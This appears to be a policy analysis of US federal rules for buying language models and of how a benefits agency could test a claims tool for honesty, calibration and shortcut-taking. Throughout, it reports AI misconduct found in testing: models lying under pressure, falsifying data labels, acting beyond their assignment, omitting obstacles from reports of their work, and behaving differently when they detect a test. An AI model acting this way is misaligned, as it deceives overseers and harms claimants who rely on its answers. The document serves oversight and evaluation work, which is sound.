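M-26-04 implements Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025. The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires language models to be truthful when users ask for factual information or analysis. They must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The ideological neutrality principle bars them from manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas".

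Vought's memo covers every language model an agency buys, whether or not its use is high-impact, so the rules apply to an assistant that edits press releases as well as to the claims tool. They also apply to models built into other software. The main exceptions are national security systems, models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Vought still wants agencies to check open-source models before using them.

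In every solicitation for a language model, the agency must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles.

The card is the only one of the four likely to contain test results, and Vought does not specify which results it must include. Hickok (2026) warns in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that without a minimum level of detail, vendors can give generic answers that agencies cannot compare. Developers publish little about calibration, so an agency that accepts the standard card will probably learn nothing about how well calibrated the model is.

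Hickok also objects that complaints about a model's outputs go to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest. M-26-04 partly addresses this by requiring each agency to set up its own process for staff to report violations. But that process is for agency users, so a claimant who gets a false answer may still be able to complain only to the vendor.

The agency must make the relevant requirements material to the contract, so that it can terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. For existing contracts, it should add the requirements "to the extent practicable", and no later than before it exercises an option to extend. Hickok calls this wording a massive loophole because most large developers already had federal contracts. xAI, for example, signed an 18-month agreement in September 2025.

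M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Contracts signed before then should keep their terms, but the memo would no longer require agencies to include those terms in new contracts.

### The optional request for honesty scores

An agency that wants more than the four basic documents can choose from a longer list. These items are the most useful for the claims tool:

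- what the developer did in training that affects whether outputs are factual
- the standing instructions ("system prompts") on how to respond when information is incomplete or contradictory
- benchmark scores that measure "bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy"
- features that make the model cite its sources
- any filters, instructions or extra training added by a vendor that did not develop the model.

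An agency can easily overlook a vendor's system prompts. In the earlier pressure test, one sentence about monthly closures changed dozens of the tool's answers, and a vendor's system prompt could have a similar effect without the agency knowing it exists.

The request for honesty scores is optional, and the "or" allows a vendor to answer with an accuracy score alone. Vought suggests asking how the vendor carried out its bias tests but not how it produced its benchmark scores, so the agency would have to ask about that separately.

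Vought also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The benefits agency will therefore find it hard to demand a copy of the model to probe. It could still ask the vendor to run a probe and report the result without revealing the weights. If the agency buys through a reseller, this would require the original developer's cooperation.

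Neither M-26-04 nor M-25-21 requires any of these scores to appear in an impact assessment. A contracting officer might file them with the purchase records while the programme office writes the assessment from its own accuracy tests. The independent reviewer could then read the whole assessment without learning that the vendor had reported a high rate of lying by the model.

### How truth-seeking differs from honesty

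The truth-seeking principle concerns whether a model's answer matches the facts, while researchers who study honesty check whether it matches what the model internally represents as true. The two standards give opposite results in the benefits office examples. The outdated income limit broke the truth-seeking principle even though it was an honest answer, and the assurance that a claimant's form had arrived on time met the principle even though it was dishonest.

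The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty is also narrower than calibration, because it applies only when information is incomplete or contradictory. If the only specialist's report is too faint to read, the claims tool must acknowledge the problem. But if the file is complete, legible and consistent, the requirement doesn't apply, even if the tool is bad at reading long files. The tool could then state 99% confidence in every answer without breaking this part of the principle, although its wrong answers would still be untruthful.

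The principle also applies only when a user wants factual information or analysis, so a model could put false claims in a politician's press statement, as in the MASK example, without clearly breaking it. A caseworker who asks whether a report is in the file is asking for a fact, so the principle does apply to the model's answer.

### Whether the principle is a workable standard

Hickok supports the aims of M-26-04 but argues that language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual, and that OMB does not explain how they should do so. This is a good reason not to rely on a model to check itself, but a weaker objection to the truth-seeking principle, because examiners can check the model's answers against the file. When a question has a settled answer, truth-seeking is easier to test than honesty because the tester only needs to know that answer.

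The lack of a threshold is a more serious problem. The claims tool gives about 4,000 wrong answers a year, and each breaks a rule that models "shall be truthful". No current model could meet that rule if an agency applied it literally, so the agency must turn it into a measurable requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on files the vendor has never seen.

The principle is much harder to apply where people dispute the right answer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and to make them a primary criterion in buying AI. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* raises the question of what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions. Nobody has an answer key for that task, and an official could mark down a model for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

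The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared contracts, proposed to write the principles into its contract terms. Software companies and civil liberties groups objected. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked GSA to limit vendors' duty to "commercially reasonable efforts". The privacy organisation EPIC (2026) and three other groups called the principles ill-defined and asked GSA to remove them.

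Enforcement is uncertain too. Hickok quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, telling a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model are "pretty harsh". She points out that agencies kept expanding their use of Grok after a coalition including her own organisation complained of its conspiratorial output, such as scepticism about the Holocaust death toll. Her account dates from March 2026 and doesn't show what officials did privately, but it suggests a vendor's risk of losing a contract depends heavily on whether officials want to act.

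The principle still gives the benefits agency a legal basis for requesting evidence about false answers, and a remedy if the vendor won't fix them, provided the contract specifies the task, the test and the minimum score.

### The testing terms of M-25-22

Hickok says that M-25-22 requires independent evaluation when agencies acquire AI systems, but that M-26-04 does not mention such a requirement for language models. The omission may matter less than she suggests, because Vought presents M-26-04 as complementing M-25-22 and expects agencies to comply with both. An agency buying a language model can therefore still cite M-25-22 when it wants someone other than the vendor to run the tests.

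Hickok warns that developers can tune their models to popular benchmarks, many of which the industry wrote itself. Independent testing reduces this risk, and testing on the agency's own files, as described earlier, avoids it. But an outside laboratory could still confirm the 92% accuracy figure without testing whether the tool contradicts itself under pressure.

Citing M-25-22, Vought also advises agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds AI features or components to a model already under contract. Without such a term, the agency may hold a system card for a model it no longer uses. M-25-22 also provides for a shared repository of best practices, which is to include sample transparency terms from GSA.

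These terms help only if agencies use them. Hickok quotes a government statement that USAi, a federal platform that offers several vendors' models, has no guardrails "beyond those provided by our model providers".

### The Energy Department's letter

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The Energy Department's acquisition letter of 8 May 2026 gives its contracting officers a ready-made clause. It applies where AI is a predominant function of what the department is buying, which appears narrower than M-26-04, which covers any language model. For now, it also excludes management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of the department's national laboratories.

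The clause defines truth-seeking as being "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations". OMB's version requires the model to acknowledge uncertainty in its answers. The department repeats OMB's version elsewhere in the letter, but a vendor could meet the clause's definition by listing the model's weaknesses in a manual instead. A caseworker using the claims tool would need a warning on the particular file that the tool can't read, which a general note about faint scans would not give her.

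Another part of the clause comes closer to requiring honesty by forbidding the vendor from designing or configuring the system so that it "obscures or misrepresents the limits of the system's reliability". An agency could argue that a tool misrepresents its reliability if it reports 99% confidence on every file but is right on 92%. The clause does not mention calibration, though, so the vendor could dispute that reading.

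Vendors must check every year that the system still complies, and provide a summary of the results on request. They must also supply, on request, benchmarks for "accuracy and reliability" in the government's areas of use. OMB's optional list included honesty in this item, but the department's clause does not. If the department reports repeated or systemic inaccurate or misleading outputs, the vendor must take reasonable corrective measures at no extra cost. The department can withhold payment if the vendor fails to cure a material breach.

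The letter also requires an AI impact assessment before the department issues a solicitation or, for simplified purchases, before award. M-25-21 requires one only before deployment. The earlier deadline should help, because an official who finds a gap at this stage can still write a test into the contract. The assessment must cover eight subjects, including privacy, data quality, bias testing, explainability and human oversight. Neither honesty nor accuracy is among the eight, although the letter separately calls for minimum accuracy thresholds in solicitations.

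### The Pentagon's templates

The Pentagon followed on 20 October 2026 with a memo from John Tenaglia, its principal director for pricing and contracting policy. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), which relies on reporting by DefenseScoop, lists the memo's three attachments. One helps the office that needs the AI choose which documents to request, another supplies wording for solicitations, and the third does the same for the contract.

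If an output appears to break the principles, the department can send the vendor a written notice, and the vendor has 15 business days to respond, MeriTalk reports. Three weeks is reasonable for investigating a disputed answer but a long time to leave a faulty tool running. At 50,000 claims a year, the benefits agency would process about 3,000 claims in that time. The agency should keep the right to stop using the tool immediately, whatever deadline it gives the vendor.

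Compliance with the principles is mandatory, but defence offices can adapt the wording to a purchase's complexity and risk. An office could use that freedom to add an honesty test or to ask for very little. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports concerns that officials could apply the broad language unevenly and that it could deter smaller contractors.

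### GSA's clause and its notices of model changes

GSA's clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), it covers GSA purchases where a language model is a material feature and will receive or produce government data. An agency that buys outside GSA's contracts would have to write similar terms itself.

After two rounds of public comment, GSA dropped most references to the "Unbiased AI Principles". Vendors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman sees the change as a sign of how unworkable the original requirement was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the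 Center for Democracy & Technology also prefers the shorter version but thinks an administration with a political agenda could still interpret it broadly.

"Reasonable efforts" is a weaker promise than truthfulness, since a vendor could keep it and still supply a model that gives many false answers. But the clause also lets the government run automated assessments of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and other factors it chooses, and suspend use at any time. The right to run assessments is probably more useful to the benefits agency than the vendor's promise, because the agency could use it to run the pressure test without having to persuade the vendor that honesty falls under truth-seeking.

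The clause also sets deadlines for telling the government about changes and problems. These four matter most for testing:

| Event | When the vendor must give notice |
|---|---|
| A material change, such as adding or replacing a language model | 30 calendar days before |
| A developer's decision to retire a model | Within 5 business days of the developer's notice |
| A change that materially worsens truthfulness or performance, increases bias or weakens safeguards | Within 7 calendar days |
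| A material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours of learning of it |

Thirty days is enough for the benefits agency to rerun its tests on a replacement model, if examiners have already marked a fresh set of files. The seven-day notice is less dependable because the vendor has to detect the decline first. A vendor that measures only speed and uptime could make its model less truthful and not know to report it. A reseller may also hear about a change late, since Legal 500 notes that it may depend on the model's developer for the information.

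Two other terms help with the shortcut tests described earlier. Vendors may not use government data to train or improve their models unless the contract expressly allows it, so the agency's test files are less likely to end up in the next version's training data. Systems that work in several steps must provide a summary of the steps they record. If the claims tool answered "present" and cited page 212, the summary might show whether it had opened that page. But as MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* points out, the clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning, so the summary would not show whether the tool represented the report as missing when it answered "present".

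### What two system cards let an outsider check

Vendors are most likely to send system cards as evidence. Earlier sections described results on honesty and related behaviour from two current cards, xAI's for Grok 4.6 and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how far an outsider could check four of those results.

| Card | Result | Who ran the test | What an outsider would need to repeat it |
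|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | Lied in 1.90% of cases on MASK-Rectified | xAI | xAI's exact rule for excusing role-play |
| Grok 4.6 | Gave in to a user's wrong answer in 0.04% of cases | xAI | The questions and the grading method |
| GPT-6 Astra | Falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs | Apollo Research | Apollo's scenario |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs | UK AI Security Institute | The institute's simulation |

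The honesty score for Grok 4.6 is the easiest to partly check. An agency with access to the model could run MASK's public examples and grade the answers by the ordinary rule. The result would not reproduce xAI's 1.90%, but the agency could compare it with the scores of other models tested the same way.

The sycophancy figure is harder to interpret without the number of different questions. A rate that rounds to 0.04% implies at least about 2,200 answers, but these could come from many different questions or from a few repeated hundreds of times.

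The two Astra results include counts, so a reader can work out the margin of error, and they come from organisations other than OpenAI, so neither tester was evaluating its own product. But an agency still learns about them through OpenAI's document, and Apollo itself put little weight on its low rates. The fourth result is the most relevant to reward hacking, because Astra went beyond the puzzles it had been given, though it does not show how often the model would take a shortcut on a benefit claim.

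An official can't use these figures to rank the two models on honesty. xAI measured false statements under pressure, while Apollo looked for covert action in a simulated job, and a model could do well on one test and badly on the other. Outsiders can't repeat some results in other cards, such as Anthropic's monitoring figures for Mythos 5.1, which come from use inside the company.

System cards also vary over time. Hickok reports that xAI published no card when it first released Grok 4. The card it published later acknowledged deception, sycophancy and political bias but gave no meaningful detail on how xAI was reducing them, and the card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias".

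The benefits agency can make the answers more comparable by specifying what it wants. A request to vendors might read:

> List every test of honesty, deception, sycophancy or reward hacking that you or an outside organisation ran on the exact model version offered. For each test, give its name and version, the number of distinct questions, the number of repeated runs, the instructions and settings, and the grading rule. Report separate counts of honest, dishonest and evasive answers. State who ran the test and whether you could withhold or edit the results. If you have not tested for one of these behaviours, say so.

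M-26-04 allows such a request if it is directly relevant to the two principles. The final sentence is worth including because a test missing from the card may not have been run, or may have had a bad result.

### Federal tests of frontier models

The government could in principle test the main commercial models once and share the results with every agency. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a testing programme for frontier models (the most capable ones), but for a different purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities. Participation is voluntary, and developers that take part give the government access to qualifying models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners.

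The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation objects that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. Independent assessment would make the cyber results more credible, but it would not give a benefits agency any evidence about honesty, because a model's ability to break into computers is very weak evidence of whether it reports a missing document truthfully.

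The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the process remained confidential, and CBS News (2026) found on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework. Without the text, an agency cannot tell whether the framework tests for deception or reward hacking.

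National security agencies have separate instructions, which do not apply to the benefits agency. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and requires tests for security and reliability, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026).

### Whether agencies can use the Commerce Department's results

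The Commerce Department's testing centre would be the natural source of honesty results for civilian agencies. Its work on cheating appeared earlier under the name CAISI, but it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The department hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director.

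The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more attention and money. Neither group has yet identified a finding that the arrangement changed.

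An agency can still use the centre's older advice on reviewing transcripts, blocking internet access and hiding answers, which applies to any model, including those released since the centre stopped publishing. The centre's cheating rates are less useful because they describe models from 2025 or earlier. The benefits agency has no new public results from the centre to cite for a current model in an impact assessment.

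Agencies might get results privately, but M-26-04 does not direct them to the centre or require vendors to pass on what the centre told them. The benefits agency could still write to the centre and ask for government test results in its request to vendors. If a vendor replies that the results are confidential, the contracting officer should record that answer, since it is different from having no results.

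Public results from outside the US government are easier to obtain. The UK's AI Security Institute has published cheating rates for recent models, and private testers such as METR and Apollo also report on commercial systems. The Associated Press notes that developers can restrict testers' access or stop using them, which limits the testers' independence. None of these organisations has tested the claims tool with the agency's instructions and files. Their results can help the agency choose which models to consider and which failures to look for, but the agency itself has to measure how the tool behaves on benefit claims.

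## Adding honesty tests to an assessment

The benefits agency can put its honesty tests into an impact assessment without a new law or memorandum. M-25-21 lists seven items that an assessment must cover "at a minimum", and Vought encourages agencies to add practices of their own. All of the test results fit under those seven items.

### Where each test fits

An agency can add every entry in the first three columns of this table to its own assessments. The entries in the last column would require an instruction from OMB, because one agency cannot bind the others.

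| Test | Item | Why it fits there | What only OMB could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | B | It measures an aspect of model capability | One measure for all agencies, so that officials can compare results |
| Shortcut checks | B | They show whether a test score reflects capability | A rule that makes the advice on overfitting binding |
| Pressure tests | C | They show how the tool could harm claimants | A requirement for every agency |
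| Retests after a model update | D | Item D already calls for test procedures after significant modifications | A common trigger or interval |
| Unresolved concerns | F and G | The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs | A duty to answer each comment before signing |

Pressure tests belong under item C because they measure what a model tends to do, while item B concerns what it can do. Item C also requires the agency to describe how it plans to reduce expected harm, so if the claims tool falsely answers "missing" when its instructions mention monthly targets, the agency has to record a planned remedy along with the test result.

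Item D should make any change of model a reason for a short retest, even if the vendor describes the change as minor. Under M-25-21, an update is a significant modification if it meaningfully alters the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations misleading. An agency often can't know whether a new model version does that until it has tested it.

OMB writes the instructions for the use case inventory, so only OMB can make every agency report publicly whether it ran an honesty test. As a less formal option, the Chief AI Officer Council, which OMB chairs and which has the job of developing shared templates, could circulate an assessment template with rows for these tests. Agencies could ignore it, but it would give officials with no experience of honesty tests a form to copy.

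An agency's own rule is also easier to drop than one from OMB. The Department of Homeland Security revised its AI directive in September 2026 to let its Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in it, including the bans on certain uses. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the officer must consult relevant officials, document the reasons and stay within government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that a waiver requires no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date.

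If the department added a pressure test to that directive, its Chief AI Officer could waive the test on those terms. If OMB made the test a minimum practice, the officer could still waive it, but only under M-25-21's stricter waiver rules, which require a public summary.

Agencies can also ask for evidence through their contracts. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that under the Pentagon's October templates, officials may request information about a model's evaluations, depending on its intended use and risk. The guidance also requires compliance from subcontractors involved in supplying the AI, which could help an agency that buys through a reseller.

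### An addendum for the claims tool

This one-page addendum uses the invented results from earlier sections. It assumes that the agency chose model B, whose confidence figures separate the doubtful files from the rest, and that the checklist test found no sign of copying.

| Item | Test and sample | Result | What it supports | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Calibration on 1,000 closed files | 784 right of 800 at 98% confidence, and 136 right of 200 at 68% | Staff can use the confidence figure to choose which files to check | Give every 68% file a full check, and sample the rest |
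| B | Checklist shortcut on the same 1,000 files | 846 right of 920 with a correct checklist, and 74 right of 80 with a wrong one | The tool does not appear to copy the checklist | No change |
| B | Invented dates in 100 files with every report date removed | The tool invented a date in 30 | It fills in a required field when it should refer the file | Add a "date unreadable" option and retest |
| C | Pressure from a monthly target, on 184 documents the tool had found | 46 answers changed to "missing". An irrelevant sentence changed 6 | A target in the instructions can make the tool contradict itself | Keep targets out of the instructions, restrict who can edit them, and retest |
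| C | Clinic names in two copies of 200 files that lack a report | Wrongly "present" in 36 copies with the chain's name and 12 with another | The chain's name affects the answer | Hide clinic names from the tool and retest |
| D | 500 files with and without a sentence announcing a test | 45 answers changed. An irrelevant sentence changed 12 | Results from formal tests may not hold in daily use | Recheck 200 live files a month, and repeat all tests after a model update |

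The entries for the reviewer and the signing official could read:

> Item F: The clinic test covered only one company, so the tool may favour others. Nobody has measured how many of the tool's mistakes caseworkers catch in 12 minutes. Item G: The official will sign when the tool invents no dates in 300 new files and passes two other tests, each on 300 new documents. One tests the effect of a monthly target, and the other tests the effect of a clinic's name. In each, the share of answers that change must be less than three percentage points above the share that change because of an irrelevant detail. The agency will test caseworkers and the tool together within three months of deployment.

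An official who saw only the 92% accuracy figure would have had no reason to delay. With the addendum, the official has three faults to fix before deployment and one open question to answer soon afterwards. M-25-21 does not require officials to set such conditions, but an agency may make them a standard part of item G.

The condition on dates is demanding but realistic. If the tool invents no dates in 300 files with unreadable dates, the agency can be 95% confident that it invents them in fewer than about 1% of such files. In the earlier example, 1% of the 50,000 yearly claims, or 500, had unreadable dates. The agency could then expect at most about five invented dates a year, compared with 150 before the fix.

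### How many test runs are enough

The 1% figure comes from a short calculation. If a tool fails on a share *p* of files, the chance that it gets through *n* independent runs without a failure is:

> P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound:

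> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 runs with no failures, the bound is about 1%. An office that handles 100,000 files a year could therefore pass this test and still have up to 1,000 failures a year. One failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The same formula shows how many runs a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing a rare behaviour at least once:

> n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

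| How often the behaviour occurs | Runs needed | Expected cases in 50,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5 |

GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one Apollo Research scenario. A tester who ran that scenario 300 times would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no falsification.

The runs must also be independent. If the agency tests 30 files ten times each, it has 300 runs but may learn little more than it would from testing each file once, because the tool will often handle the same file the same way. In the worst case, the upper bound is about 10%, not 1%. Repeated runs show how much the tool's answer to one file varies, but to estimate failures across the caseload, the agency should add more files.

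Both calculations assume that the tool behaves the same way in tests and in daily use. Suppose it recognises 90% of the test files as tests and never misbehaves on those. Then only about 30 of the 300 runs show how it behaves in daily use, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 10%. To catch a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 live files, the agency would need about 30,000 test runs. If the tool recognises every test, adding more runs will not reveal the behaviour.

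If the tool behaves worse in tests than in actual use, as the models in OpenAI's November study did, its true failure rate could be lower than the measured rate.

The planned recheck of 2,400 live files a year avoids this problem and would have about a 91% chance of including at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 behaviour. The examiner still has to recognise the behaviour, which is easy for an invented date but harder for a dishonest entry of "missing".

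### Matching the tests to the system

M-25-21 calls for risk management in proportion to the risk from a system's intended use, so an agency should not run every test on every system. The choice of tests depends on what the system produces and the harm it could do.

| System | What it produces | Tests to run |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner that classifies X-ray images of cargo | A label and a confidence score | Calibration and shortcuts |
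| An assistant that drafts letters and summaries | Statements | The same, plus pressure tests, questions it cannot answer, and users who insist on a wrong answer |
| An agent that can open files, update records and send messages | Statements and actions | All of the above, plus tests of whether it stays within its assignment and reports accurately what it did |

The scanner makes no assertions to test for honesty, but it could rely on a cue such as the port where the image was taken. If the vendor later adds a written explanation to each label, the agency should add the tests used for an assistant.

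How much testing a drafting assistant needs depends on who uses it. A press office may need only a short test, while caseworkers who summarise medical evidence need pressure tests that use their own instructions and files. M-25-21 encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks, so two offices that use the same model, instructions and type of file could reasonably share one set of results.

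Agents need tests of their actions because an accurate final answer may not show how the agent reached it. The OpenAI card for GPT-6 Astra lists a test called "Broken Search Tool" under the heading of avoiding deceptive interactions with users. An agency could build a simple version of its own by locking one of ten claim records and asking an agent to update all ten. The agent should report that it updated nine. Testers would count how often it claims to have updated all ten or omits the locked record from its report, and check the system's own log to see whether it tried to get around the lock.

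### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of how the model tended to behave. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose the actions it had taken. It also went beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform, without checking back for instructions.

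The model had improved in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports progress on "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. A test that counts only completed tasks would probably reward persistence. An agency comparing the two models on task performance alone could therefore have preferred the one OpenAI shelved.

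This is good evidence that propensity tests can change a major commercial decision, but the decision was OpenAI's alone. The company ran the tests and decided what counted as good enough. Neither Rai nor Mint gives the model's scores or the threshold it missed, so an outsider can't tell how far short it fell.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which also covers a related model, GPT-6.2 Sol, has a section on "Blocker Deception". According to the passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

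OpenAI therefore released a model with a weakness in reporting accurately on its work, the same general area as one of its reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. The weakness may be milder in the new model, but judging that would require scores for GPT-6.1. The card also reports that the new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which makes its test results less certain.

A tool used by the benefits agency that omits obstacles might not report that it skipped 40 unreadable pages of a claim file. The agency does not accept that risk for disability claims, though OpenAI may consider it acceptable for a general product. The agency should ask for the rate in the system card and then count omissions when the tool processes the agency's files.

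### Four institutional objections

Agencies may reply that they lack the skill and money for this work. The benefits agency's examiners would need about 500 hours to determine the correct answers for 1,000 files at 30 minutes each, while the tool should save 15,000 staff hours a year. The calibration and checklist tests reuse those files. Most of the other tests need someone who can edit documents, send them to the model and count the answers. Examining 2,995 files would take about 1,500 hours, a tenth of the yearly saving, so the agency should reserve samples of that size for behaviour that would do serious harm.

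Most agencies can't do other work, such as simulating more than 54,000 tasks, as OpenAI did, or analyzing a model's internals. They should get that evidence from vendors and spend their own time on tests that require the agency's files. The objection is strongest for an agency like the SBA, which had no process for identifying high-impact uses. It needs to create one before it adds anything to the form.

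Central testing would be more efficient for questions that have the same answer at every agency. Twenty agencies would gain little by each running MASK's public examples on the same model, and Vought already tells agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance. However, agencies cannot tell from a central result whether monthly targets will change the claims tool's answers. They would also have to find a central tester that publishes its results, since the Commerce Department's centre has stopped publishing.

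A third objection comes from M-25-21, which says that risk policies should contain "the minimum number of requirements necessary" for trustworthy and responsible use. That wording leaves room for an honesty test if officials cannot judge a system's trustworthiness without one, as with a claims tool that contradicts itself under pressure. But it is a good argument against running the same test on a meeting-room scheduler.

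If assessments become much longer, more offices may also decide that their systems are not high-impact and skip the assessment. Even under the current rules, several agencies reclassified systems shortly before the April 2026 deadline. An agency should therefore start with a few tests that could change its decision. It could also require a short version for widely used assistants whatever their classification, which would give offices less reason to avoid the high-impact label.

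Finally, if OMB set a minimum MASK score, vendors could train their models to reach it, or change the grading as xAI did when it began to excuse obvious role-play. Passing would then be weaker evidence of honesty each year. The agency can limit this by keeping its test files private, writing new pressure sentences for each round, and reporting counts of honest, dishonest and evasive answers instead of a single score.

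The agency still needs a threshold for its own decision, because without one an official can sign off whatever the result. The conditions in sample item G serve as that threshold, and the vendor doesn't need to see the files behind them. OMB could likewise require agencies to run a test, report the counts and explain their decision, without setting one score for every system.

### Proposals and duties abroad

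The closest published proposals concern the release and assessment of frontier models rather than agency forms. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for shelving the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. An agency already makes part of that decision because it can refuse to use a released model, though its refusal protects only the people it serves.

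The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, to assess frontier models' cyber capabilities. These centres face restrictions on outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

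The same arrangement could be adapted to test honesty. A research centre could run standard tests on the language models that agencies use most, keep the questions secret so that vendors can't train on them, and give every agency the results. Existing staff and contracts would make this cheaper to set up, but benefits agencies would need a sponsor willing to pay for tests unrelated to defence or cybersecurity.

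The European Union's AI Act sets comparable duties. As adopted in 2024, Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and Article 27 requires public bodies that deploy many of these systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Neither article mentions honesty or calibration. A European benefits office could therefore complete its assessment with an accuracy figure and a description of possible harms, and leave out the same tests as an American one.
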